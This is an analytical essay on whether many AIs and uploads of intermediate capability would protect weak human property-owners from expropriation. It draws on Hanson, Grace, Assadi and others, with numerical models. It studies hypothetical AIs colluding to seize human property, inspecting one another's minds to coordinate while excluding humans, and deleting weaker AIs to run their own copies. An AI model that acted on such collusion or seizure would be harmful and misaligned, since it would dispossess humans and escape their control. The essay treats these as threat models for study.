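# Does a smooth gradient of capability levels protect the weakest agents from expropriation?

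## The question and the two opposed answers

AI systems may one day do nearly all the work that people are now paid to do, while people still own much of what that work depends on. People disagree about whether these owners could keep their property, and the debate usually considers only humans and very strong AIs. But there may also be many kinds of agents with capabilities between the two. These agents might protect the property of the weakest or help the strong take it.

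Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, described a world in about 2100 to the writer Guive Assadi in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). AIs do basically all the work, earn wages and hold property. Humans own land and companies, live off the proceeds and buy what the AIs make. A woman in that world might own a field and some shares in a power company, but nobody wants to buy her labour. The agents more capable than her range from a neighbour with a brain implant, through a software copy of her late brother and an old AI that still does simple bookkeeping, to a series of better AIs, up to the systems that design the power stations. The best of them could take her field without much trouble, and the question is whether the others would let them.

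A population like this one, with many levels of ability and no large gap between neighbouring levels, forms a capability gradient. Its intermediate agents are those between the weakest and the strongest. The woman is better off than many people alive today because she owns something that could be taken. According to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and as of 2022 about 42% held no stocks.

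### Property and power

The woman is a rentier, an owner who lives on property and no longer sells useful work. Rentiers can lose their place without any theft. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Beren Millidge compares a humanity of rentiers with the landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution owning most of the capital and controlling politics, and lost its dominance within one or two centuries. If the old owners capture 99% of the value in each economic generation and newcomers get the rest, the old owners' share shrinks geometrically and falls below half after 69 generations. Millidge thinks incumbents capture less than 50%. At exactly 50%, they would hold under 1% after seven generations. The old owners may still live better than before, as many descendants of aristocrats do.

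Expropriation here means taking an agent's property without its consent and without fair payment. It is total when nothing is left. Lawyers use the word more broadly. UNCTAD's *Expropriation*, a guide to investment treaties from the United Nations' trade and development body, also covers lawful takings, for which the state owes compensation. If a government takes a farm to build a railway and pays the farmer the full price, lawyers would call that expropriation, but it doesn't meet the definition used here. The lawyers' idea of indirect expropriation is also useful here. IISD's *Indirect expropriation* defines it as state interference that strongly depreciates an investment "even without a direct taking of property". If the AIs that run the water supply cut off the woman's field, she keeps the deed but loses most of the field's value.

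Whether anyone can stop a seizure depends on power, which differs from capability. Capability is what an agent can work out and do. Power, which decides a conflict, is capability multiplied by numbers, hardware, weapons and allies. Trammell and Patel argue that an agent can have real power either because others cannot produce without it or because it could destroy what they have, and that many people may keep the second kind of power after losing the first. Their example is a disgruntled worker with an engineered virus. Agents of low capability can therefore have some power. But a small lead in capability can also become a huge lead in power if the more capable agent makes a million copies of itself. So the step ratio, meaning the power of one level divided by the power of the level just below it, can be large even where capability rises in small steps.

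Two of the woman's neighbours began as humans. An augmented human is a living person with abilities raised by drugs, gene editing or implants. An upload, also called an emulation or em, is a working software copy of a particular human brain. The economist Robin Hanson, who has written at length about uploads, said on the Jim Rutt Show podcast that they could copy themselves and would typically run at about 1,000 times human speed. An upload would then experience most of a century in one calendar month, after which Hanson estimates it would need to retire. If he is right, retired uploads would soon far outnumber new ones, and many of the retirees might be rentiers too.

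How much room there is for agents of intermediate capability depends partly on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a fast takeoff, lasting perhaps days or months, one system might become stronger than everyone else combined. No alliance of intermediate agents could then stop it. Assadi accepts this, and told AXRP that property rights are "not that good of a solution" in that case. The disagreement is about a slower takeoff, or at least a world in which many AIs have to coexist.

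### Yes and no

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, gives the hopeful answer. Each AI that owns something needs the others to respect its ownership, and seizing human property would weaken that respect for everybody. The gradient is part of the defence because he pictures AIs at several levels of capability, each afraid of being expropriated next. His argument does not require humans to be useful, unlike that of Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, who in *AI Rights for Human Safety* base peace between humans and AIs on repeated small trades that benefit both sides. A woman with nothing to sell can take part in those trades only as a customer. On Assadi's account she is still safe, because robbing her would damage other owners' confidence that their property is secure.

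Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer no in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that many comparable AIs will exist, but grant it for the sake of argument. Two AIs could then agree to respect each other's property without agreeing to treat most of the Earth as human property. Robbing humans also wouldn't give an AI a reputation as a thief among other AIs, just as a farmer's neighbour doesn't consider him a thief for taking his hens' eggs and will still do business with him.

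They add a technical reason. Two AIs might be able to inspect each other's minds for honesty, or jointly build a third AI that both trust. Humans could not do this, because they could not tell an honest design from a rigged one. The AIs would then have a working system of property that excluded humans.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also expects AIs to coordinate on taking human property while respecting one another's. He says this has often happened when groups without power held a large share of the wealth. He gives no examples there, so we have to look at the historical cases to see how far it is true.

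The hen is a good example for two parties but a poor one for five, because nobody in the barn stands between her and the farmer. In the woman's world, the bookkeeping AI stands between her and the newest systems. It may be unable to inspect those systems or to check a jointly built AI for hidden tricks, and once its trade disappears it will have only its savings. It could well decide that its own position is uncomfortably close to the hen's.

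An intermediate agent might also decide that it resembles the weakest agents but be unable to protect them. A reader who commented on Millidge's essay expected several levels of superhuman ability, with the lower levels "utterly unable to check the power of the higher levels". The weakest agents' safety therefore depends heavily on both whom the intermediate agents think they resemble and whether they have enough power to act on that view. Optimists mostly argue about the resemblance, while the pessimists' best point is about the power.

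### Smooth progress, and smooth populations

Smooth progress in AI over time doesn't guarantee a range of capability levels at any one time, though the two are easily confused. Near the end of the AXRP interview, Assadi mentions his assumption that there will be many levels of AI. Filan replies that he had already listed the worry of each AI about smarter successors, "which I guess implies that". But that worry doesn't imply that many levels will exist at once. If developers released a slightly better AI every six months, deleted the old one and gave its hardware to the new one, progress would be smooth, but on any given day the world would contain humans, the newest AI and nothing in between.

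Many capability levels could also coexist even if progress stopped. Assadi points out that nobody wants to build a huge model for simple, repetitive work, so an economy might always use tiny models alongside huge ones.

These facts support different kinds of protection. An AI fears being next only if it expects to become weak some day, through continuing progress or some other threat to its position. A coalition against the strong needs members who exist now, so it matters what "retirement" means for an old AI. If its developer switches it off, it can't help anyone, but if it keeps running and keeps its savings, it becomes another rentier, with the same interest in secure ownership as the woman with the field. The number of separate agents also matters. Filan asked about one AI that pulls ahead slowly and about twenty that take off fast. Assadi thought both cases were less dangerous than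 a single AI taking off fast, but more dangerous than many taking off slowly.

A population can also vary smoothly in ability and still be divided in two by law or by kind. In *Prefer law to values*, Hanson (2009) reports asking his law and economics students what should happen if he chose to become a robot. They said he should lose all human privileges. Becoming a robot need not have weakened his mind, so the students were drawing the line by what he was made of.

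Law already draws lines of this sort. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) assumes that under any acceptable scheme of AI rights, humans will keep a right to protection from AI harms, both as individuals and as a species. It bases this right on human rights treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), digital people will by default have no legally protected rights. The woman's brother could therefore have owned the field, but his upload could not, despite having the same memories and skills.

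The line between biological and artificial owners currently favours humans. If AIs came to write the rules, they could just as easily use the same line to deny humans protection from expropriation. When a line is so obvious that everyone expects protection to stop there, a smooth spread of abilities does not by itself remove it.

Removing it from the law would not make the weak any stronger, either. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon do almost everything of economic value. The robots mostly serve other robots, and humans dwindle to a minority of consumers and voters with little political power, without any special law against them.

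### What agents in the middle might do

Intermediate agents could protect the weakest in these ways:

- They may oppose a seizure because of the precedent effect, the rise in every remaining agent's risk of expropriation that one expropriation causes.
- A wide range of machines, uploads and mixtures of human and machine may blur the dividing line, so that nobody can tell where a seizure would stop.
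- Where the middle and the top are evenly matched, the weak may become pivotal, which means that their support changes which side wins.
- Bystanders who care nothing for the weak may still step in to keep the strong from growing stronger on what they take.

They could also bring expropriation sooner:

- They may take the property for themselves, since they too are stronger than its owner.
- The strong may recruit them with a share of the proceeds or a promise of safety.
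- They may replace the weak as trading partners, and so end whatever reason the strong had to keep the peace with them.
- Strong agents may settle their quarrels by compensating one another with the property of the weak.

One agent can be on both lists, since the bookkeeping AI may fear the precedent expropriation would set and also want the field for its own servers. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that a human economy and an AI economy on one planet may come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, and that capable AI may then capture all physical capital. Each added level of agents between the two brings the landowner possible allies, but also more agents that want the land, some of which may prefer to take it without paying.

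Nine cases can help show which effect is stronger. Each has at least three parties, with someone between the strong and the weak, and the fate of the weakest is either on record or follows from stated assumptions. Requiring a party in the middle excludes conquests such as the British colonisation of Tasmania, where a very strong group met a very weak one with hardly anyone in between.

Two of the cases are proposals. Hanson and Katja Grace propose a common law with no clear line between humans and machines, and Assadi proposes AI property rights. Two more are families of formal models, one about coalitions that eliminate their rivals and one about strong parties that take goods from weaker ones. The historical cases are the middle class in struggles between rich and poor, and the Cherokee, whose land both settlers and governments wanted. The last three cases are uploads and augmented humans,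 the AI systems of 2026, and experiments in which AI agents of unequal ability deal with one another. The models give exact conditions, but these depend on assumptions about what the agents want. The historical outcomes are real, but everyone involved was human, and no one could copy himself. The questions for each case are who stood in the middle, what they gained, and what the weakest kept.

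## Hanson and Grace: one law and no clear line between humans and machines

The earliest of the nine cases comes from *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994). Hanson considered what would happen if uploads refused to repay their loans and seized other people's capital by force. He compared this with a revolt in which short people kill all the tall people in one night. Short people might well win if they all acted together, but Hanson argued that they don't try because blond people might be killed next, and nobody knows where the killing would end. Short people also live among tall people everywhere, and some of their closest friends are tall.

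Hanson saw more violence between groups that live apart, such as wars between neighbouring nations, revolts by ethnic minorities against governments run by other ethnicities, and slave rebellions. He therefore wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people, and to lend and sell through the same institutions. He thought it unwise to treat uploads as property or tax them especially heavily, and in a footnote he extended the argument to any AI capable of wanting to revolt. Peter Salib, co-author of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, has a similar worry about present law. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), he said that treating AIs as the property of their makers or owners probably makes catastrophe more likely, and that giving them a small set of private-law rights might make it less likely.

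### What it costs to rob a small group

Hanson returned to the question in 2009, when readers of his blog kept raising the possibility that future robots would exterminate humans. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he pointed out that the rest of society could agree to get rid of retirees, the sick or the idle rich. Organising this would be expensive, so it would be worthwhile only if the victims owned enough to cover the expense. Success would also have a precedent effect, making the next round easier to organise and giving each participant more reason to fear becoming a victim later. Hanson counts that fear among the drawbacks of the first round.

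Some invented numbers illustrate how strong the effect might be. Suppose 900 strong agents own 10 units each and 100 weak agents own 1 unit each. Taking everything from the weak yields 100 units, or about 0.11 for each strong agent. If the strong were otherwise safe, and the seizure gave each of them a chance of just over 1% of later losing everything, they would lose on average. But if the weak owned 100 units each, every strong agent would gain about 11 units and more than double its wealth. The chance of later losing everything would then have to exceed 52% for the strong to lose on average.

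So fear of precedent protects the weak best when they have little worth taking. Most of Hanson's examples, apart from the idle rich, are people with little to take. The woman with the field belongs to a class of landlords and shareholders, so her case is much closer to the second calculation.

Hanson thinks integration further discourages expropriation. A group with connections throughout society hears early about a plan to attack it. Its members can retaliate against the planners or resist the attack, and their disappearance would disrupt the lives of everyone who dealt with them or cared about them. Hanson also lists a further defence, which is to suggest another group to attack instead. This protects the group that does it, but an intermediate agent under threat could save itself by suggesting somebody weaker, and the woman would then be worse off for having it as a neighbour.

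In another post that week, Hanson asked his readers to imagine that they had to leave their country and choose a new one. They would look for a place that paid well for their skills, sold things cheaply and kept theft under control, rather than consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. Someone choosing a country to retire in can ignore the pay, and Hanson thinks humans will be in this position once robots are vastly more capable. Humans would still need the robots to respect property, and he thought this most likely if the robots used the same law among themselves and with humans. The comparison is a little generous, because a retiree can study a country's law before moving there and leave if it changes, while humans would have to live under whatever law the robots kept.

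### Grace's account of law

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, at first thought it unlikely that law could protect humans from far stronger machines. It seemed that an AI would rob a human whenever the property was worth more than the cost of stealing it plus anything the human might produce with it. She later changed her mind somewhat, because this calculation involves one AI and one human, and she doubted that it applied to a society with many of each.

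Grace's essay starts from a group without law in which no member is stronger than all the others combined. Whichever coalition is strongest at the moment does what it likes, including stealing. The group as a whole would do better without this conflict, but it continues because those on top keep gaining from it. Law ends this when a very large group commits in advance to side with the victim in any smaller conflict. Grace uses "law" to mean only rules that serve this purpose. If politicians made it legal to steal from Lebanese people, she would count that as breaking the law.

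The arrangement lasts until a majority of the group, weighted by power, changes its mind. Grace thinks punishment helps keep the majority in place. Anyone who wants to defect has to persuade members with more than half of the power to switch sides at about the same time, before word reaches someone who will report the plot. The people he approaches risk punishment too, even for keeping quiet, so they have good reason to ignore or expose him. A bigger conspiracy is also easier to notice and looks more deserving of punishment.

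Even with no risk of punishment, many agents might refuse to join a seizure, because success would leave them in a smaller group with a record of robbing minorities. Members of that group would more readily expect others to join the next attempt, and so would be more willing to join it themselves. Some agents could be confident of staying on the winning side, but the rest might become the next minority. Grace expects both the threat of punishment and the fear of precedent to deter machines too, because neither depends on human nature.

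Human empathy may not carry over to machines. Grace suspects that most people would refuse to rob a powerless minority even if it were perfectly safe. The safety of the elderly or the left-handed is therefore poor evidence that law protects them, since kindness would protect them as well. This weakens the comparison with retirees. She suggests looking instead at people whom most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities and the dead. She believes they usually fare much better than they would without law, but says she hasn't looked into it extensively. Conformity may also be a partly human trait. It slows the start of a seizure, but once enough agents have changed sides it brings the others over faster.

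A large gap in power between AIs and humans looks dangerous on this account, but Grace says the number of powerful agents matters more than the gap. Three agents who together have as much power as everyone else can arrange a takeover more easily than millions can. If the powerful are numerous, they have as much trouble conspiring as any other large population, and the number of powerless people living beside them makes little difference.

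Grace worries most about an obvious dividing line, such as humans having one set of courts and AIs another. An AI that proposes taking human land can then expect support from other AIs, because each of them expects the rest to join, so they need much less secret plotting. The line also weakens the precedent effect. If society has no other division as clear as the one between humans and AIs, robbing the humans looks like a special case, and AIs need not conclude that they will be next.

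Grace therefore thinks humans might be safer among a vast range of robots and human-robot mixtures, because it would be hard to see where the law could stop applying. She would also like humans and robots to trade and form friendships, and warns against designing separate laws for them from the start.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described a similar population in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), a reply to George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, who wanted to treat inheritable genetic modification as a crime against humanity. They feared that a new species would consider ordinary humans fit for "slavery or slaughter", or that ordinary humans would strike first. Bostrom thought two separate species much less likely than a continuum of differently enhanced people that overlapped with the unenhanced. He added that the tallest 90% of people could already kill or enslave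 the shortest 10% but don't. He made an exception for a being, or a small group, capable of taking over the planet.

Hanson's paper includes a gradient of capability but only partly explains how it would protect the weakest agents. He attributes peace to laws and institutions, but doesn't explain why a continuum would keep the strong from changing them. Grace's account of shared expectations provides that explanation.

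### Is it really so rare?

Readers of Hanson's post objected that genocide is common. One counted hundreds of documented wars and genocides per century and added that it would take only one to exterminate humanity. Another found in a database of armed conflicts that about 2.16 wars begin each year and that most last days or weeks, with a small but real chance of an enormous one. He thought governments might have killed 250 million people in the twentieth century, but he still sided with Hanson because even in that century violence killed far fewer people than ordinary medical causes did.

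The woman with the field wants her class of owners to last indefinitely, so that comparison is the wrong one for her. A low yearly risk is reassuring to someone who expects to live for 80 years, but at a risk of one in a thousand per year, the chance of getting through a thousand years is about 37%. If AIs run as fast as Hanson expects uploads to run, they could go through a thousand years of politics in one calendar year.

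The record of killing fits some of Hanson's argument, since he said in 1994 that violence is more common between separated groups. The Rwandan genocide, which a reader raised as an example of easy coordination, fits it less well. Hutu and Tutsi lived in the same villages and often married each other, but their identity cards recorded which group each person belonged to. This is evidence against relying on integration as a defence, and it strongly supports Grace's claim that a clear line is dangerous.

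Hanson relies on integrated groups hearing early about plans against them, but a reader replied that if uploads think thousands of times faster than biological humans, the plan will be under way by the time the humans hear of it. An intermediate agent, such as a bookkeeping AI, could help even if it were too weak to fight. If it noticed the plan in time, it could warn other possible victims, provided it thought it was at risk too.

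Retirees have another protection that neither Hanson nor Grace discusses at length. Nearly everyone who works expects to be old one day, so a worker who votes to rob pensioners is voting to rob himself a few decades later. Short people don't expect to become tall, and AIs won't become biological humans. The retiree comparison works only if the strong expect to be weak later, which is why Assadi's proposal relies so heavily on AIs' fear of becoming obsolete.

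### A smooth scale with a line across it

Height is a convenient example for Hanson and Bostrom because it varies smoothly and tall people are hardly more powerful than short ones. In a population of humans, uploads and AIs, there might be gaps between capability levels and large differences in power.

Age varies smoothly, but in most countries people gain the vote on a particular birthday. Legislators could just as easily draw a line through a population of agents that mix human and machine traits, for instance between owners with no biological brain tissue and everyone else. Hanson's students drew such a line when he imagined becoming a robot. Mixed agents would also care which side they were on. If AIs were about to exclude biological owners, the upload of the woman's brother would have good reason to insist that he was a machine.

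James Hughes, who directs a think tank on emerging technologies, doubts that people will take sides according to how human they are. In *Beyond The Human Race*, he observes that people with pacemakers or nose jobs feel little solidarity with one another, and that few of them think they are leaving humanity. He expects future quarrels to be about who gets access to enhancement. If so, some of the strongest agents might side with the weakest against other strong agents, and the biological line would matter less. But Hughes is writing about modified humans, who have human parents and friends, and an AI may have neither.

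The other problem is that the top level may have more power than all the others combined. Suppose a society has five levels, and each level as a whole has twice the power of the one below it. If the levels have 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units of power, the top level has 16 of the 31 units. Adding more levels below doesn't help, because the top level always holds a majority when each level has at least twice the power of the one below. If each of the five levels had only 1.5 times the power of the one below, the top level would have 38% of the power and would need allies from lower levels, who have more reason to fear the precedent of expropriating the weakest.

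Grace's majority is a majority of power, so frightened agents in the middle can block a seizure only if the confident agents at the top hold less than half the power or can't act together. A million independent AIs at the top would have to organise in the way she thinks is hard, but copies of one AI that shared its plans would hardly need to organise.

### The exchange with Chalmers

In a 2010 paper on superintelligence, the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that a powerful AI with the wrong values would bring disaster. Hanson replied in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that people have three main reasons to fear those unlike themselves. They may fear strangers as such, being outbid by richer rivals for scarce things like houses with sea views, and war and theft. Trade, contracts and treaties already let people live in peace with strangers who have different values. Hanson recommended modest savings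 and secure property as protection against being outbid. To prevent war and theft, he wanted humans and robots to live among one another under the same institutions, so that many natural alliances would include both.

Hanson (2012) took this further in *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict*, a commentary for a philosophy journal. He argued that the conflicts Chalmers described are common between generations. He proposed strictly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts, in a passage he quoted on his blog in *Chalmers Reply #2*. The old would save for their later years and pay the young to preserve certain loyalties. Their descendants would hesitate to break such contracts for fear of "further unraveling of contract practice" on which much else depends.

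In this version, intermediate agents have a clear role. A generation of AIs that has overtaken humans, and expects better AIs to overtake it, will soon want retirement contracts of its own. That gives it a reason to enforce older contracts, which benefits the humans who hold the oldest ones.

Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, answered that AIs would differ from humans in power far more than the young differ from the old. Humans might have less to offer AIs than the AIs could gain by ignoring them. He also thought it "far from clear" that AIs would have much incentive to respect the human legal system, and he mentioned what tends to happen when invading societies meet indigenous ones. Humans would therefore still need the AIs' values to fall within a suitable range, the concern Hanson had called a distraction.

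The objection about payment is weaker than it looks, because under Hanson's contracts humans have already paid through their savings, as pensioners have, and don't need to keep offering anything. The objection about the legal system is harder to answer. AIs may well need contracts, but they could exclude humans from contract law, just as Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to exclude humans from property rights. This would alarm other AIs only if they saw the humans' contracts as similar to their own.

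They might not even have to break a contract. A reader of Hanson's blog imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. The AIs would pay for a lifetime supply for everyone who already needed oxygen, but newcomers would have to buy their own. The reader also noted that hyperinflation could wipe out inherited wealth. One law for all would permit both measures, and the woman could still hold title to her field.

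### Would the AIs stick together?

In later writing, Hanson has argued against the assumption that AIs would all be on one side. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he asks why people so readily treat AIs as an alien group, and attributes this partly to prejudice against "a metal mind". He has said elsewhere that he can believe AIs will become powerful, but not that they will naturally form a coalition against humans. One sympathetic reader compared AIs to clever people, who could probably defeat everyone else if they united, but who have different interests and don't think of themselves as a side.

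A critic replied that European powers fought one another constantly and still divided much of the world between them. They could do so as long as each preferred a share of the land to a war over it, even if they disliked one another and agreed on little. The critic also pointed out that many AIs, unlike clever people, might be copies of the same model, or might have similar training and so similar values.

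Hanson argued that comparisons with conquest and with the horses that humans replaced don't fit AIs, because humans build AIs, and AIs begin inside human society and work for particular people. Horses didn't build humans, and humans didn't start out as servants of particular horses in a society run by horses.

To test whether this would help, the critic imagined an island called Atlantis, which Europeans discover in 1500. High cliffs keep out European armies, so Europeans come as slaves, craftsmen and traders, on terms the Atlanteans choose. For religious reasons, no Atlantean may learn a European language or understand European ideas. This rule represents humans' inability to keep up with AIs. By 1800 Europeans outnumber Atlanteans 100 to 1 and run nearly the whole economy. The critic thinks the Atlanteans should expect to lose their rights or their lives long before then, however gradually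 and peacefully the Europeans arrived.

The island is a hard test because the rule against learning leaves every Atlantean on one side of the language barrier and every European on the other. That is about as clear a line as Grace could fear. Augmented humans and uploads would be like Atlanteans who broke the rule. Such Atlanteans could read the Europeans' contracts and warn their relatives about what was coming, but they could also work for the Europeans, who would probably pay them more than Atlantis could.

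## Assadi's proposal: AIs at many levels that each fear being next

Guive Assadi bases his proposal on the idea behind Hanson's retirement contracts, that AIs which expect to become obsolete have a reason to protect the obsolete. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He argues in his essay that AIs should have the right to earn wages, own property and make contracts, because an AI with savings would be reluctant to do anything that made those savings less secure. He defended the argument at length in a February 2026 conversation with Filan on episode 48 of AXRP.

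AIs can't have savings in this sense today. As Salib told Filan (2025, episode 44), if OpenAI's chief executive took all the coins in the digital wallet of one of the company's models, the law would treat the coins as already his. An AI in that position has little to lose if property stops being safe.

Assadi thinks people respect property mainly because they expect others to, not because of any instinct. He points out that hunter-gatherers ridicule, shun and sometimes murder a skilled hunter who refuses to share his kills. His modern example is Alaska, which has roughly $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war if Alaska resisted. Assadi thinks they hold back mostly because everyone else would then wonder who was next, and would work and invest less. Filan replied that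 his own position is much like an Alaskan's, whereas an AI that does everything useful is in a very different position from a human who does nothing.

As an example of the economic damage, Assadi cites Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and tried to do away with money. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and the population of Moscow and St Petersburg by almost 60%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so it's hard to know how much of this the seizures caused. The case also differs from that of the AIs, because the Bolsheviks were robbing the people who ran the factories and grew the grain. AIs that robbed the woman with the field would lose no managers or farmers, so the harm would have to come from other AIs fearing they would be next.

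### The A AIs

Assadi asked Filan to imagine humans as the weakest group, below three kinds of AI that divide the work among themselves. A AIs are the weakest of the three, B AIs are medium, and C AIs are really good. If the stronger AIs start taking human property, Assadi expects the A AIs to think, "Oh, this is not good. We could be next."

Filan wasn't convinced that they would. The A AIs still do useful work, so the others could expropriate only the agents that produce nothing, and the A AIs would be safe.

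Assadi answered that the A AIs would be safe only for now. One day nobody will need them either, but they will still own what they have saved, which will put them in the same position as humans. If they have helped to establish a rule that useless owners can be stripped of their property, it will apply to them too, so no agent that plans to stop working should want such a rule.

This is a good reply to the line Filan proposed, because agents cross that line as they age. It's less good against a line between humans and AIs, since an A AI will become useless but will never become human. Whether the A AIs fear being next therefore depends heavily on how they interpret the seizure. The stronger AIs take the same land whether they say they are taking it from humans or from idlers, so the A AIs have to guess which description will guide the next seizure.

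The first post in Dwarkesh Patel's series *Classical Liberal AGI* also compares humans with pensioners. Patel estimates that an American with a six-figure income gives roughly 20% to old people, and says such earners pay because it's easier than becoming an outlaw or emigrating. A reader objected that groups that lost all their economic power but kept their political power seem rare or nonexistent. American pensioners can vote, and Assadi's A AIs might need some comparable power once they stop working.

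Filan also asked what would happen if progress ended and some AIs, being as good as AIs can ever be, had no successors to fear. Assadi thought that was far away, and said that even then fashions and ways of organising companies would keep changing. The AIs best at making rubber bracelets for one fad might not be the best at making products for the next. He also suggested that AIs might want to retire and enjoy their money, though he didn't want the argument to depend on it.

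### A strike by the weaker AIs

Assadi thinks that even if the strongest AIs are safe from ever being replaced, they may still have to worry about the AIs they employ and trade with. In Filan's numerical example of this case, the smartest possible AIs make up 60% of the workforce, weaker AIs make up 40%, and humans do no work. If the strongest AIs rob the humans, the weaker ones may fear that they are next and refuse to work for the same wages. The strongest could perhaps manage without them, but the cost might exceed the value of what they took.

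The weaker AIs in this example need only be worth hiring and frightened enough to ask for more pay, even if they would lose a fight and don't care about humans. But Filan noticed that the weaker AIs, unlike humans, run on computers. The strongest AIs could kill them and run more copies of themselves on the same machines, whereas someone who conquered Alaska couldn't copy himself.

This temptation could be large. In an invented example, the strongest AIs own 60% of all wealth, the weaker AIs 36% and humans 4%. Robbing only the humans would make the strongest AIs about 7% richer, while robbing both groups would make them about 67% richer. The weaker AIs might have protected the humans by threatening to strike, but their wealth, nine times that of the humans, also gives the strongest AIs more reason to rob both groups.

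Assadi answered that computers are much easier to wreck than land. AIs that saw expropriation coming could blow up their own data centre, leaving nothing to steal. Filan expected owners to guard computers better as they became more valuable. Assadi said the opposite had happened so far, since an early computer filled a locked room and he has dropped his own many times. They agreed that the question was open. To deter an attack, the AIs would also have to make the threat beforehand and be believed, and they might not be able to reach the switches in the building where they run.

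Assadi's other reply was that if an economy always needs small models, whoever killed the present ones would have to build more. Even if that's true, it doesn't protect the small models' savings, because the new ones would start with nothing and the strongest AIs would keep what the old ones had owned. The need for replacements would help only if the new models learned what had happened to the old ones and became less willing to work or save.

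### How much fear is enough?

The invented example of 900 strong agents and 100 weak ones follows a general rule. Suppose a coalition that owns a share S of all wealth seizes the humans' share, H, and divides it among its members in proportion to what they already own. Each member's wealth then grows by the fraction H/S. Ignoring the costs of the seizure, a member does better to hold back if the precedent effect, here its added risk of later losing everything it owned before the seizure, is greater than H/S.

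With the same invented shares as before, 4% for humans and 60% for the coalition, H/C is 4/60, so a member should hold back if the seizure would raise its risk of being robbed later by more than about 6.7 percentage points. If later robbers would take the loot too, the threshold is H/(C + H), or 6.25 points.

If humans owned 1% and the coalition still owned 60%, an increase of 1.7 percentage points would be enough. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most of the world's property, because they will earn higher wages than humans and invest the money. On this calculation, humans become safer as their share shrinks, even if they grow richer in absolute terms.

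The dangerous period is when AIs already have the power to take human property but own little themselves. If humans owned 60% of everything and the coalition 30%, the precedent effect would have to exceed 200 percentage points, which is impossible. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar case in which a city's laws give most of the property to mice and oblige the human residents to obey them. They predict that the mice will end up with little or no real power, though they can't say when. The H/C condition leads to the same prediction for the mice, but to a more hopeful one for humans who own 4%.

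Taking only part of the humans' property doesn't change the threshold if later robbers would take the same fraction. A coalition that seizes a tenth gains a tenth as much, and each member risks losing a tenth as much later. But a small seizure may frighten owners less, so fear could be less likely to prevent gradual expropriation.

The way the coalition divides the loot also matters. If every member gets an equal amount, those who own the least gain the most relative to what they have, and an AI with no property has nothing to lose. This supports Assadi's case for letting AIs own things. But the newest AIs will probably be the strongest and will have had the least time to save, so they may care about a precedent for expropriation only because of the wealth they expect to have later.

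An A AI may also prefer that nobody rob the humans and still join in, because if the others are going to do it anyway, staying out leaves it with the extra risk and none of the land. Filan raised a related worry. Each AI might have a small chance, say 0.5%, of starting an expropriation, and once it began the others would have less reason to hold back. With 100 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would start is about 39%, and with 1,000 it is above 99%. A long gradient with many agents therefore has more possible first thieves. Assadi conceded that a chain reaction was "somewhat concerning", but thought AIs might police one another, since the thief would be damaging a system they all used. However, the AIs would have to actually do this policing, and fear of being next isn't enough to ensure that they would.

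### The last level

The precedent effect can't restrain AIs that will never face stronger ones. If everyone knows that the C AIs are the last and strongest kind, the C AIs can rob whoever they like without worrying about what a stronger kind will do to them.

The B AIs can predict that the C AIs will rob them as soon as doing so is profitable, whether or not the B AIs have been kind to humans. Since restraint won't protect the B AIs, they may as well take what they can from the levels below. The A AIs can follow the same reasoning, so they have no reason to spare the humans either. Restraint fails first at the top level and then at each level below it, and adding D and E levels doesn't help if everyone knows that E is the last.

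The model in *AI Rights for Human Safety* has the same difficulty with time. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation between humans and AIs emerges in their model only if the number of rounds is not fixed in advance. If both sides knew which round was the last, neither would have future trade to protect in that round, so neither would cooperate. Expecting this, they would have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and so on back to the first.

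Doubt about which level is last can stop the unravelling. Suppose the coalition in the earlier example, with a threshold of 6.7 points, knows that stronger AIs would certainly rob those who had robbed humans and spare those who hadn't. A 7% chance that stronger AIs will ever exist is then enough to make the coalition hold back. If robbing humans would raise the chance of being robbed by those AIs by only 20 points, the coalition holds back only if the chance that they will ever exist is more than about one in three.

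Filan gave a reason to think the doubt would last for some time. It would be an odd coincidence if humans had already made every big leap in the ability to coordinate, and nearly as odd if exactly one were left, so an AI that had just made such a leap should suspect that another was coming. But Filan also thought the leaps would run out eventually. At that point Assadi has to rely on the strike, because AIs that know they are the last can still lose money if weaker workers stop trusting them. In the earlier example, a permanent fall of about 7% in their income would cancel what they gained from the humans. But AIs that can do all the work themselves don't face that loss.

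### Could the AIs agree to rob only humans?

The A AIs will stay calm only if the stronger AIs convince them that only humans will be robbed. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would be easy, since AIs may be able to inspect one another's minds, or redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a forum post written partly in reply to Hanson, goes further and argues that AIs would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves if they could merge by combining their goals into one. It would then be futile to preserve today's laws in the hope that AIs would share them with humans.

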